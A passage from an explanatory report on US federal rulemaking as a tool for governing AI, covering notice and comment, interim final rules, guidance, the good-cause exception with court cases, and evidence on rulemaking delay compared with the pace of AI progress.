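# Interim rules and informal guidance as tools for governing AI

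## How federal rules are normally made and what the exceptions are

In the United States, Congress usually writes statutes in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to fill in the detail by making rules. Rules that bind the public are called legislative rules, and they have the same legal force as a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, sets the ordinary procedure for legislative rules, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public, answers the significant ones and then publishes the final rule.

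Federal agencies normally make binding rules through notice and comment, inviting public comments on a proposed rule before they issue a final one. An agency that wants to govern a fast-changing technology can sometimes act faster by issuing an interim final rule or guidance instead. An interim final rule has the force of law from the start, and the agency usually invites comments afterwards. Guidance, such as a policy statement, an interpretation of a statute, or a page of frequently asked questions (FAQs), explains how the agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion, but it is not binding. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government might license AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that AI methods will change faster than an agency can revise its criteria through notice and comment, and they ask Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of that process. Until Congress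 does, agencies have to work with the existing exceptions.

### Notice and comment, step by step

An agency can make rules only where Congress has given it the power by statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what such a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. On questions of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has it for general limits on what AI models can do. A rule that Congress has not authorised is invalid whatever procedure the agency follows, even if it takes public comments.

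Agency staff then draft the text, the legal justification and, for an economically significant rule, an analysis of costs and benefits. If the rule will make ten or more people answer the same questions or file the same reports, the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires a separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. Mark and Scher say this approval takes up to 208 days, but the stages they list total 208 days before OMB begins its own 60-day review.

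The draft rule goes to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces this review to an executive order that President Reagan issued in 1981. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with an order that kept much of the process and, as amended, remains in effect. OIRA checks "significant" rules for consistency with the President's policy preferences, examines the cost-benefit analysis and gathers the views of other agencies. According to Dudley (2021), in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*, OIRA reviews a rule once before the public sees the proposal and again before the agency publishes the final rule. Each review can take up to 90 days.

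After the first review, the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Section 553 of the APA, which sets out the procedure, requires the notice to state the legal authority for the rule and either the rule's terms or the subjects and issues involved. The current text, reproduced in vLex's *Rule making*, also requires the notice to include the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

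Anyone may then comment, mostly through Regulations.gov. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days. Mark and Scher give 30 to 60 days as the normal range, with 180 for some complex rules. The agency must consider the comments and, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), respond to the significant ones. Mark and Scher overstate this duty when they write that the agency must respond to every comment. It can answer identical letters once and doesn't have to answer irrelevant remarks. The agency may change the rule at this stage, but if the final text departs so far from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, a court may find the notice inadequate, and the agency then has to propose the rule again.

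The agency publishes the final rule in the Federal Register with a statement of its basis and purpose, which can run to hundreds of pages for a contested rule. The rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. For a major rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the wait is normally 60 days.

People and companies whom the rule injures can then sue. A court can cancel the rule, a remedy called vacatur, if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right, skipped a required procedure, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary or capricious", for instance by ignoring an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. Less often, the court sends the rule back to the agency for repair and leaves it in force meanwhile (remand without vacatur). Public comments matter in these cases because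 they and the agency's answers are part of the record on which judges decide. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally use the same process that produced it, according to Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP, 2025).

### The exceptions

Good cause is the exception that matters most for binding rules. An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes that finding, with brief reasons, in the rule. Courts read this exception narrowly. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which issued safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii without notice and comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. A court upheld the decision.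 Courts also accepted the exception during the oil crisis of the 1970s, when federal officials feared that advance notice of a price freeze would set off a rush to raise prices. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adds cases in which delay would leave a rule in conflict with a new statute or court decision. The "unnecessary" category covers minor matters, such as technical corrections of no interest to the public.

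An agency with good cause can publish a final rule without taking comments. Many agencies issue an interim final rule instead and typically announce that they will answer significant comments and publish a revised final version. The interim rule is binding until that version replaces it. For uncontroversial matters, some agencies use a direct final rule, which takes effect after a comment period unless someone objects, in which case the agency typically withdraws it and starts again with a proposal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. They cited good cause for 77% of those major rules and 61% of the others. Interim final rules made up roughly 15% of all major rules.

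The exception for military and foreign affairs functions has a broader effect because it exempts rules from all of section 553, including the 30-day wait. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Administrative procedures* (2024), expressly classes arms export licensing, for example, as a foreign affairs function. According to Migala (2024), in *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception*, agencies have increasingly relied on this exception, and litigants have increasingly challenged it. To decide whether it applies, some courts ask whether public procedure would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", while others ask whether the subject "clearly and directly" involves a foreign affairs function.

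In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a determination that claims as foreign affairs all efforts by any agency to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rubio issues broad declaration on foreign affairs exception*. Read literally, that would include exports of AI chips. An analysis in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, predicted that federal courts would not accept the determination, and Donohue (2026) finds that courts have narrowed the exception. Agencies sometimes take public comments even when they claim the exception. The Justice Department did so for its rule on bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data because an executive order required it to, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

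The APA also exempts two kinds of guidance, interpretive rules and policy statements, from notice and comment and from the 30-day wait, because neither is supposed to bind anyone. Agencies use interpretive rules to explain how they read a statute or regulation. *Perez*, for example, concerned a Labor Department statement that mortgage-loan officers qualified for overtime pay under its existing regulations. Agencies use policy statements to explain how they plan to use their discretion, such as which violations their enforcement staff will pursue first. On its *Guidance Portal*, the Department of Health and Human Services counts FAQs as guidance and says it cannot use guidance to create new legal requirements. Courts sometimes find that a document labeled guidance is actually a binding rule.

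Rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice, such as a rule on which office receives an application, are also exempt. Agencies can also invoke this exception for more significant rules, as the Energy Department did in July 2025, together with good cause, for its revised procedures on environmental review. Section 553 also exempts matters of agency management and personnel, and of public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, so an agency that attaches conditions to a research grant does not have to propose them first. Congress can write further exemptions into particular statutes.

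### The tools side by side

| | Notice-and-comment rule | Interim final rule | Policy statement or FAQ | Letter to one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone within its scope | Everyone within its scope | Nobody in law, though companies may feel pressure to comply | The recipient, if the letter imposes a legal duty; nobody, if it only advises |
| When it takes effect | At least 30 days after publication, normally 60 for a major rule | Usually on publication | When the agency issues it | Usually on receipt |
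| Whether the agency takes comments | Yes, before the rule binds | Usually, after it binds | Not as a rule, though an agency may invite them | No |
| How to undo it | New rulemaking, court order or act of Congress | The same, or a final version that replaces it | The agency withdraws or edits it; Congress or a court can also step in | The agency withdraws it, or a court sets it aside |
| Who can sue | Those whom it injures, once it is final | Those whom it injures, even while comments are open | Often nobody until the agency acts on it | The recipient, if the letter settles its rights or duties; others only if they can show their own injury |

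The last row depends on whether a document counts as "final agency action." *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Supreme Court's two-part test. The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must fix rights or obligations or have legal consequences. An interim final rule can meet this test even though the agency has invited comments and may amend it. Guidance often fails the second part because a company can ignore it without legal penalty, though some courts also consider its practical effect.

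Agency letters to individual companies are hard to classify. The Social Security Administration excludes statements of specific applicability from its definition of guidance, while the Congressional Research Service, in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), lists statements to a single regulated entity as a form of guidance. A letter's content matters more than its label. An agency changes a company's legal position if it writes that the company must now obtain a licence, but may not if it only expresses concern.

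Congress can also remove rules under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, which requires agencies to send their rules to both houses and to GAO before they take effect. Congress can then disapprove a rule by joint resolution, which senators cannot filibuster if it moves within a set period. The resolution needs the President's signature or a veto override. Disapproval cancels the rule as though it had never taken effect and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form without a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026), the act covers interim final rules and can cover guidance, but not orders or rules aimed at a particular party. Congress has used it against 43 rules, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026. All 43 were overturned in Congresses that began with a new President from the other party, so rules finished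 in an administration's last months are the most exposed.

### Durability, legitimacy and predictability

An agency that avoids notice and comment saves time, and may pay for it in three ways.

A measure is durable if it survives court challenges and changes of administration. Courts usually vacate a legislative rule if the agency skipped notice and comment without a valid excuse. That risk may shrink. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* covers the administration's October 2026 request that the Supreme Court decide whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court says no, a defective rule might still bind companies that never sued. A new agency head can withdraw an FAQ quickly but generally needs a full rulemaking to repeal a legislative rule. In April 2025, however, President Trump directed agencies to skip notice and comment by invoking good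 cause when repealing regulations they consider unlawful, although a federal appeals court had held decades earlier that whether a regulation is defective is itself a question worth public comment.

Legitimacy depends on who was heard and whether the agency gave reasons. The Supreme Court said in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) that notice and comment gives people fair warning and a chance to be heard, and gives the agency a chance to avoid mistakes. Some judges also see it as a partial substitute for elections, because the officials who write rules are not elected. With an interim final rule, the agency gives reasons but hears objections only after it has committed itself. An agency may issue an FAQ without giving reasons or hearing objections.

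A rule is predictable if a company knows what it requires and can trust it to hold for as long as an investment takes to pay off. Predictability differs from durability. A rule with a fixed expiry date can be short-lived but easy to plan around, while an FAQ that has stood for ten years is a poor basis for building a factory if the agency could rewrite it tomorrow. For example, the Internal Revenue Service issued a notice that narrowed how wind and solar developers could qualify for two tax credits. Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations* reports that a federal judge vacated the notice in June 2026 because the agency had not properly weighed the interests of those who had relied on its earlier position or explained the change. The developers won, but by then the rules had changed twice. Guidance can also make regulation more predictable, since a company facing a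 vague regulation would usually rather know how the agency reads it than guess.

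## What notice and comment costs in time and what it adds

An agency that skips notice and comment saves the time between a proposal and the final rule. Its staff still have to prepare the text, and in the rules that auditors have examined closely, preparation usually took at least as long.

### How long rules take

Agencies keep poor records of their own speed. When GAO asked four of them in 2008 how long rules took, only the Department of Transportation could show at the time that it routinely tracked the stages. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the auditors therefore reconstructed the histories of 16 rules that agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. They picked the rules at random from major and other significant ones, four each from the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities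 and Exchange Commission (SEC). The average rule took just over four years from the start of work to final publication. An SEC rule on electronic shareholder forums took eight months, and an FDA rule on drug labelling for physicians took nearly 14 years. These are the averages in years, worked out from GAO's timelines:

| Agency | Start of work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
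| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| EPA | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

If the agencies had done the same preparation but issued every rule as an interim final rule, they would have saved about 1.6 of the 4.3 years, and the public would still have waited more than two and a half years. EPA would have saved about a quarter of its time and the SEC about half. One rule in the sample, an FDA rule on ozone-depleting substances, came close to this. The FDA handled it as a direct final rule and published the proposal and the final text on the same day, but it still took 11 months. The true saving could be larger, because agencies do some of the early work only to prepare for comments and lawsuits, and they can draft much faster in an emergency. GAO timed only rules, not guidance.

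A 60-day comment period and a 90-day OIRA review add up to five months, but the average wait after a proposal is nearly 20 months. Agencies spend the rest of that time reading comments (which AI tools may speed up), revising their analysis and clearing the text with their own managers. Sometimes a rule waits while staff work on something more urgent. Officials told GAO that complex or novel rules take longer and that a deadline from Congress or a court can speed a rule up.

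Four rules are too few to show whether the SEC was faster because, as an independent agency, it did not send its rules to OIRA. There is some evidence against this explanation. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found barely any meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took.

GAO warned that the 16 rules it studied do not represent all agencies, and the start dates are the agencies' own best estimates. Nobody could tell the auditors how many staff hours a rule had used. EPA did report spending more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analysis for one group of seven related drinking-water rules.

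### The ossification debate

Many administrative lawyers believe that procedure has made rulemaking so slow that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, credit the main statement of this view to the law professor Thomas McGarity, who argued in 1992 that courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements for agencies since the 1970s. Judges had begun to demand detailed justifications for every rule (known as hard look review), the White House had added its own review, and Congress had added compulsory analyses. McGarity's baseline was the Federal Trade Commission, which in the 1960s generally needed one to two years to get from proposal to final rule. By his account, an average rule in the ossified period might take five years.

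The legal scholar Jason Webb Yackee and the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee tested this argument. If rulemaking had ossified, they reasoned, agencies should propose fewer rules, abandon more of them, take longer over the rest and rely more on informal documents. They collected the notice-and-comment proposals that the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990 and matched them to 2,718 final rules. Interior regulates mining, grazing, national parks and endangered species, among other things, and its main agencies existed throughout the period, which allowed a before-and-after comparison.

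Most of the predictions were wrong. Interior's yearly output of rules was more than 50% higher after 1975 than before. The department finished 89% of its proposed rules in the earlier period and 88% in the later one. The Yackees also saw no general move to press releases, orders or rules issued without public comment, but no single source tracks such documents and they could count only some kinds.

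Rules did get slower. Interior finished about 80% of its earlier rules within 200 days of the proposal, but only about 40% of the later ones. Within a year it had finished about 90% of the earlier rules and 65% of the later ones, which took roughly two years to reach 90%. Only 17 rules in the whole dataset took as long as McGarity's five years. After 1974, Interior's wildlife agency finished nearly all of its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules under the Endangered Species Act. The Yackees suggest that some of these rules were politically charged and that others depended on complex scientific evidence.

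Some of the extra time went into explanation. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. In a 1959 rule, Interior addressed the public's views only by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without describing them. In a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words on the comments and its replies.

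*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" ossification. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up at first, though the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and also found agencies issuing plenty of rules, although a survey of agency leaders is weaker evidence than dates in the Federal Register.

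Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. He accepts that agencies can issue most of their thousands of yearly rules quickly. He thinks procedure paralyses only controversial rules with high stakes, which he equates roughly with the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant. He also objects that the Yackees measured time only from the proposal. Courts can throw out a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or failed to disclose the data behind it, so agencies do much of the work before proposing it. Pierce cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollutants, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. GAO's four EPA rules show almost the same split, though two of them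 also concern air pollutants and could be in both samples.

Pierce makes a good point about the missing years but takes it too far. He applies EPA's ratio to Interior and suggests that most of Interior's rules took six to eight years. Even after 1975, the average Park Service proposal ran to about 3,200 words, and it is hard to believe that many of those took years to prepare. He also calls the slowdown at Interior relatively small, although the share of rules finished within 200 days had halved. He concedes that most studies of economically significant rules cover only one or a few rules, so nobody has tested his narrower claim on a large sample.

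The Yackees also acknowledge that an agency expecting a fight may never propose a rule, and unproposed rules do not appear in any dataset. Most of the evidence therefore concerns rules that agencies thought they could finish. A rule on the most capable AI models would probably be among the slow ones, because companies would contest it and it would depend on technical evidence that keeps changing. A rule that adjusts a reporting form might take only months.

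### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). Set beside the Yackees' figures for Interior after 1975, the growth looks like this:

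| Time since the proposal | Growth in time horizons | Share of Interior's rules finished |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3 times | about 40% (at 200 days) |
| 12 months | about 10 times | about 65% |
| 24 months | about 100 times | about 90% |

By this measure, if an agency takes two years to finish a rule, the models on the market when it comes out have about a hundred times the time horizon of the models it describes.

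The figure of 100 is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans need for each task, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a 10% error in either direction would change growth over two years to about 67 or 170 times. The trend has also shifted before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year. An official who had planned on the old rate would have expected ninefold growth over two years.

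Equal multiples also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that AI finds two-minute human tasks nearly as hard as half-hour ones. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Horizons are also most informative about work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

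How fast a rule goes out of date depends on what it requires, so even a perfect measure of AI progress would not be enough to predict it. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model with a time horizon a hundred times longer. A duty to protect a model's weights, the numbers that define it, from theft remains useful too, and arguably matters more as models improve. Delaying such rules leaves companies operating without the safeguards in the meantime, but the rules are not obsolete when they take effect.

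A fixed compute threshold applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, which officials choose as a stand-in for capability. When developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, models that officials meant to cover fall below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, models that nobody worries about rise above it. If drafting takes two years, the threshold can be out of date before it takes effect. Issuing it overnight helps only at the start, because it will still go out of date unless the agency revises it. For rules like this, how fast an agency can revise the threshold matters more than how fast it first issues it.

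### What comments bring in

The months after a proposal also let regulators gather information from public comments. AI regulators need technical knowledge that the companies they regulate are often best placed to supply, and regulators seem to want it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

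Tran and colleagues then examined what people send to AI regulators. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related dockets (the public files in which an agency collects comments) and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. In one of those campaigns, artists and small business owners accused AI companies of training on their work without consent or pay. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining comments. Checked against comments they had marked up by hand, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for citations, where 1 is perfect.

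In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, although earlier writers had argued that companies hold an information advantage over regulators. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Only individuals cited fewer sources than companies, by 38%. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies themselves. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

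Much of the evidence was very new. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. An agency drafting a proposal today might rely on studies that newer ones have superseded, and comments are one way for it to learn this before the rule binds anyone.

More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice was not confined to industry.

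Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear of information capture, in which companies get their way by overwhelming regulators with technical material. That holds for published sources, but citations are a poor measure of the facts an agency lacks. A chip maker that tells officials how long a licence would delay its orders, or a developer that describes how it stores its weights, may cite nothing and still provide the most useful information in the docket. A commenter can also cite a hundred sources, all chosen to suit its case. The researchers did not examine what each citation was for.

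The study could not measure the effect on rules either. Many of the dockets were requests for information, which agencies issue before proposing anything, and many have not led to a regulation. The study therefore shows what agencies received, not whether they used it. Tran and colleagues review a longer line of research on that question.

### Who gets heard

Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence on rules than other commenters. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with better data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Other researchers have since used computers to compare large sets of comments with final rules, and have found at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what they get. Mass comment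 campaigns have little measurable effect.

Alexander Love (2026) examined each place where an agency cited a public comment in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the agency changed nothing in the binding text between the proposal and the final rule. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, which Love attributes to agencies building a record to defend in court while keeping their own policy. Changes in the other third of cases are still a lot for a procedure that critics dismiss as a formality. The count does not show whether a change fixed a drafting error or undermined the rule's purpose, and a change that a company asked for may have been justified.

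In GAO's small sample, White House review changed rules more often than that. OIRA reviewed 12 of the 16 rules, and its reviews led to changes in 10, including changes to the regulatory text in five. In one of them, the FDA cut how long dietary supplement makers must keep reserve samples from three years to two. Interim final rules normally go through OIRA as well, so an agency that skips comments takes away the public's chance to change the text before it becomes binding, but not the White House's.

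The fairness case against comments is strong. A useful comment takes staff time, technical knowledge and often a lawyer, and a company with a large stake in a rule will pay for all three when most citizens cannot. Individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments that Tran and colleagues set aside, and the individuals who wrote long comments gave the least evidence. But the same inequality exists without a comment process, because officials still need facts, and companies with access can supply them in private, where nobody can answer. Comments on a public docket at least let a university or a civil society group see a company's claims and dispute them. None of these studies compares notice and comment with the informal alternative, which is the comparison that matters.

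AI rules that benefit from public comment also tend to suffer from the delay it causes. An agency that wants to set a compute threshold needs outside engineers to tell it which models the number will catch, but this kind of rule also goes out of date fastest while the agency waits. An interim final rule can take effect before the public comments, but the agency may not respond to the engineers' late objections. In its study of major rules issued without a proposal, GAO found that agencies often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond to them.

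## Interim final rules: the legal test and the record in court

An interim final rule binds people before they have had a chance to object to it, so its validity depends on the agency's reason for skipping comments. That reason is usually good cause, meaning that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Export rules usually rest on the foreign affairs exception instead, and some statutes authorise interim rules directly. Congress did not define the three grounds for good cause, and the Supreme Court has never set out exactly what an agency must show. Most of the law comes from the federal appeals courts, especially the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to agency rules.

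### One interim rule from beginning to end

In 2001 EPA ordered makers of heavy truck engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95% by 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system that treats exhaust with a chemical, and met the standard. Navistar chose a different method that fell short, and kept selling engines by using up its saved emission credits. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out in 2012.

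EPA can let a lagging manufacturer sell engines that miss a standard if it pays a penalty on each one, but the agency needs a rule to set the penalty. EPA officials estimated that Navistar might have only three or four months of emissions credits left. *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012), issued as an interim final rule on 31 January 2012, let manufacturers sell model-year 2012 and 2013 engines that emitted up to two and a half times the legal limit if they paid $1,919 per engine.

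EPA gave four reasons in the rule for skipping public comment. Without the rule, Navistar might be unable to certify its full range of engines. The rule changed only a few provisions, it would last a limited time, and allowing the penalties early posed no risk to the public interest. By the end of February Navistar was selling engines under the rule.

EPA also published an ordinary proposal for a permanent version on the same day and invited comments. Without waiting for that process to finish, Navistar's competitors asked EPA to suspend the interim rule, and when EPA refused, they sued and won a fast hearing. They could sue even though the rule imposed no duty on them, because it let a rival sell engines against theirs. At the hearing in May, seven months after its warning, Navistar still had credits left. In June the D.C. Circuit vacated the interim rule in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental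 Protection Agency* (2012), about four and a half months after EPA issued it.

EPA published the permanent rule in September 2012, together with its responses to the comments. The competitors sued again, and the D.C. Circuit vacated that rule too in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), because EPA had rewritten one of its criteria for offering penalties without hinting at the change in the proposal. EPA's lawyer told the judges that Navistar's circumstances had changed and that losing the rule would not harm the company. The interim rule had already helped Navistar through the months when it needed help.

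### The three grounds

In *Mack Trucks* the judges repeated an older statement that the exception "is to be narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". If any plausible reason were enough, agencies could choose whether to take comments. The judges then rejected EPA's reasons under each ground.

Notice and comment is impracticable when the agency cannot prevent a serious harm in the time it takes. The D.C. Circuit gave the examples of a threat to aircraft, a safety investigation that shows a need for immediate action, and a rule that could save miners after an explosion. The harm to Navistar, its workers and its suppliers was not comparable, because any company that misses a standard could claim similar harm and Navistar's own choice of technology had caused the problem. Economic harm can still support good cause. EPA relied on an earlier case in which the court had accepted good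 cause because delay put a whole industry and its customers at risk.

Comments are unnecessary when a rule is routine and has no real consequences for the industry or the public. EPA argued that its rule was temporary and only put numbers into an existing formula. The judges answered that every interim rule is temporary, so that alone cannot justify skipping comments. They also pointed out that EPA had first decided to offer penalties, and that the competitors disputed that decision.

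The public interest ground applies when taking comments would harm the public, which happens when announcing a rule would help people defeat it. The price freeze of the 1970s is the standard example. This ground therefore has more to do with disclosure than with time. EPA misread it by asking whether skipping comments would harm the public.

Navistar also argued that its competitors had known about the rule in advance, because EPA staff had asked them for information. The judges gave this little weight. Staff had not shown the companies a draft or asked them whether penalties were justified. The companies said staff had led them to expect an ordinary proposal. An AI regulator that consults a few large developers privately before issuing an interim rule would have the same problem.

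### How much an agency has to prove

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays for telephone services for people with hearing loss, including phones that display captions of a call. Other companies generally charged for these phones, but Sorenson Communications gave them away with the captions switched on, and the fund's costs rose sharply. In January 2013 the FCC issued an interim order without taking comments, saying the fund might run out of money. The order required users of free or cheap phones to get a professional to certify their hearing loss, and required companies to supply all phones with captions off.

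In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit found no good cause and settled how closely it reviews such claims. The court accepts an agency's factual findings and expert judgments unless they are arbitrary, but decides for itself whether those facts amount to good cause.

The FCC had found too few facts to support its case. One of its commissioners, who dissented in part, supplied the best figures. The fund had $128 million for the year and had spent $70 million in the first six months, which left $58 million to cover costs he estimated at $108 million to $159 million. The judges thought this might be a cause for concern but did not see a crisis. The FCC had not said when the money would run out, or whether that would happen before a comment period could end. It had not explained why it couldn't temporarily raise contributions or borrow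 against future ones. The judges left open the possibility that a real financial emergency could be good cause.

By then the FCC had taken comments and issued a final order, but the case against the interim order went ahead because Sorenson had breached it and the FCC had refused to pay the company as a result. The judges also rejected the final order, which had replaced the certification requirement with a minimum price of $75 for each phone to deter fraud. They found no evidence of fraud or of how a price would stop it. The idea had come from a competitor's letter, which the FCC had relied on in its interim order. The FCC then cited the interim order to justify the final one. Without an early round of comments, nobody outside the FCC had tested the idea before the agency committed to it.

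The Supreme Court was more lenient during the pandemic. In November 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued an interim final rule that required hospitals and other facilities in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Two federal judges blocked the rule, but the Supreme Court let it take effect by five votes to four in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022).

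The majority discussed good cause in only a few sentences. HHS had found that a rule in place before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths, and the majority accepted this as the "something specific" that an agency must show. It also accepted that officials had needed two months to write a 73-page rule. Justice Alito replied in dissent that vaccines had been available for ten months, that the President had announced the requirement almost two months before HHS issued it, and that HHS then gave facilities another month to comply. He argued that an agency needs comments more when it is uncertain and facing fast change, as HHS admitted it was. Because the case had reached the Court as an emergency request, the majority decided only that the government was likely to win.

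The phrase "something specific" comes from a dispute over a 2007 interim rule that divided the appeals courts. The Attorney General issued the rule to apply a new sex-offender registration law to people convicted before Congress passed it, and said that delay would endanger the public. People prosecuted for failing to register challenged the rule in seven appeals courts. The Fourth and Eleventh Circuits accepted his reason. The Third, Sixth, Eighth and Ninth rejected it, and the Eighth wrote that an agency must point to something specific that shows the harm delay would cause. The Fifth also rejected his reason but upheld the conviction because it thought the lack of prior public comment had made no difference.

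Raso (2015), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, lists eleven factors that courts have weighed in good cause cases, such as deadlines set by Congress, danger to safety, and how many people had relied on the old rules. Courts combine these factors differently each time, so Raso, a government lawyer, considers the outcomes hard to predict. An agency has a stronger case if it can point to a dated event, such as a flu season, and has evidence of what will happen if it waits.

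### Whether later comments repair the rule

If an agency reads the comments on its interim rule and then publishes a final version, a court may have to decide whether it has met the APA's requirements. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit refused to let EPA rely on comments received after a rule was issued, reasoning that officials who have already issued a rule are less open to changing it. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog compares this to editing, where people take suggestions on a rough draft more readily than on a final one. Raso cites the First Circuit in 1983 and the D.C. Circuit itself in 2004 as accepting late comments, although a 1984 survey found that most courts had refused. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson 2016) takes its title from two of the tests that judges used. Some judges asked whether the agency had kept an open mind while reading the late comments,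 and others asked whether the missing procedure had harmed anyone.

The Supreme Court rejected the open-mind test in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Federal rules required most employers' health plans to cover contraception. In 2017 three departments issued two interim final rules that exempted employers with religious or moral objections, and gave the public 60 days to comment. Pennsylvania sued within a week, and a judge blocked the rules. The departments answered the comments and published final rules in November 2018 that changed almost nothing. The Third Circuit had held that the departments lacked good cause for the interim rules, and that the near-identical final rules showed they had never been open to persuasion.

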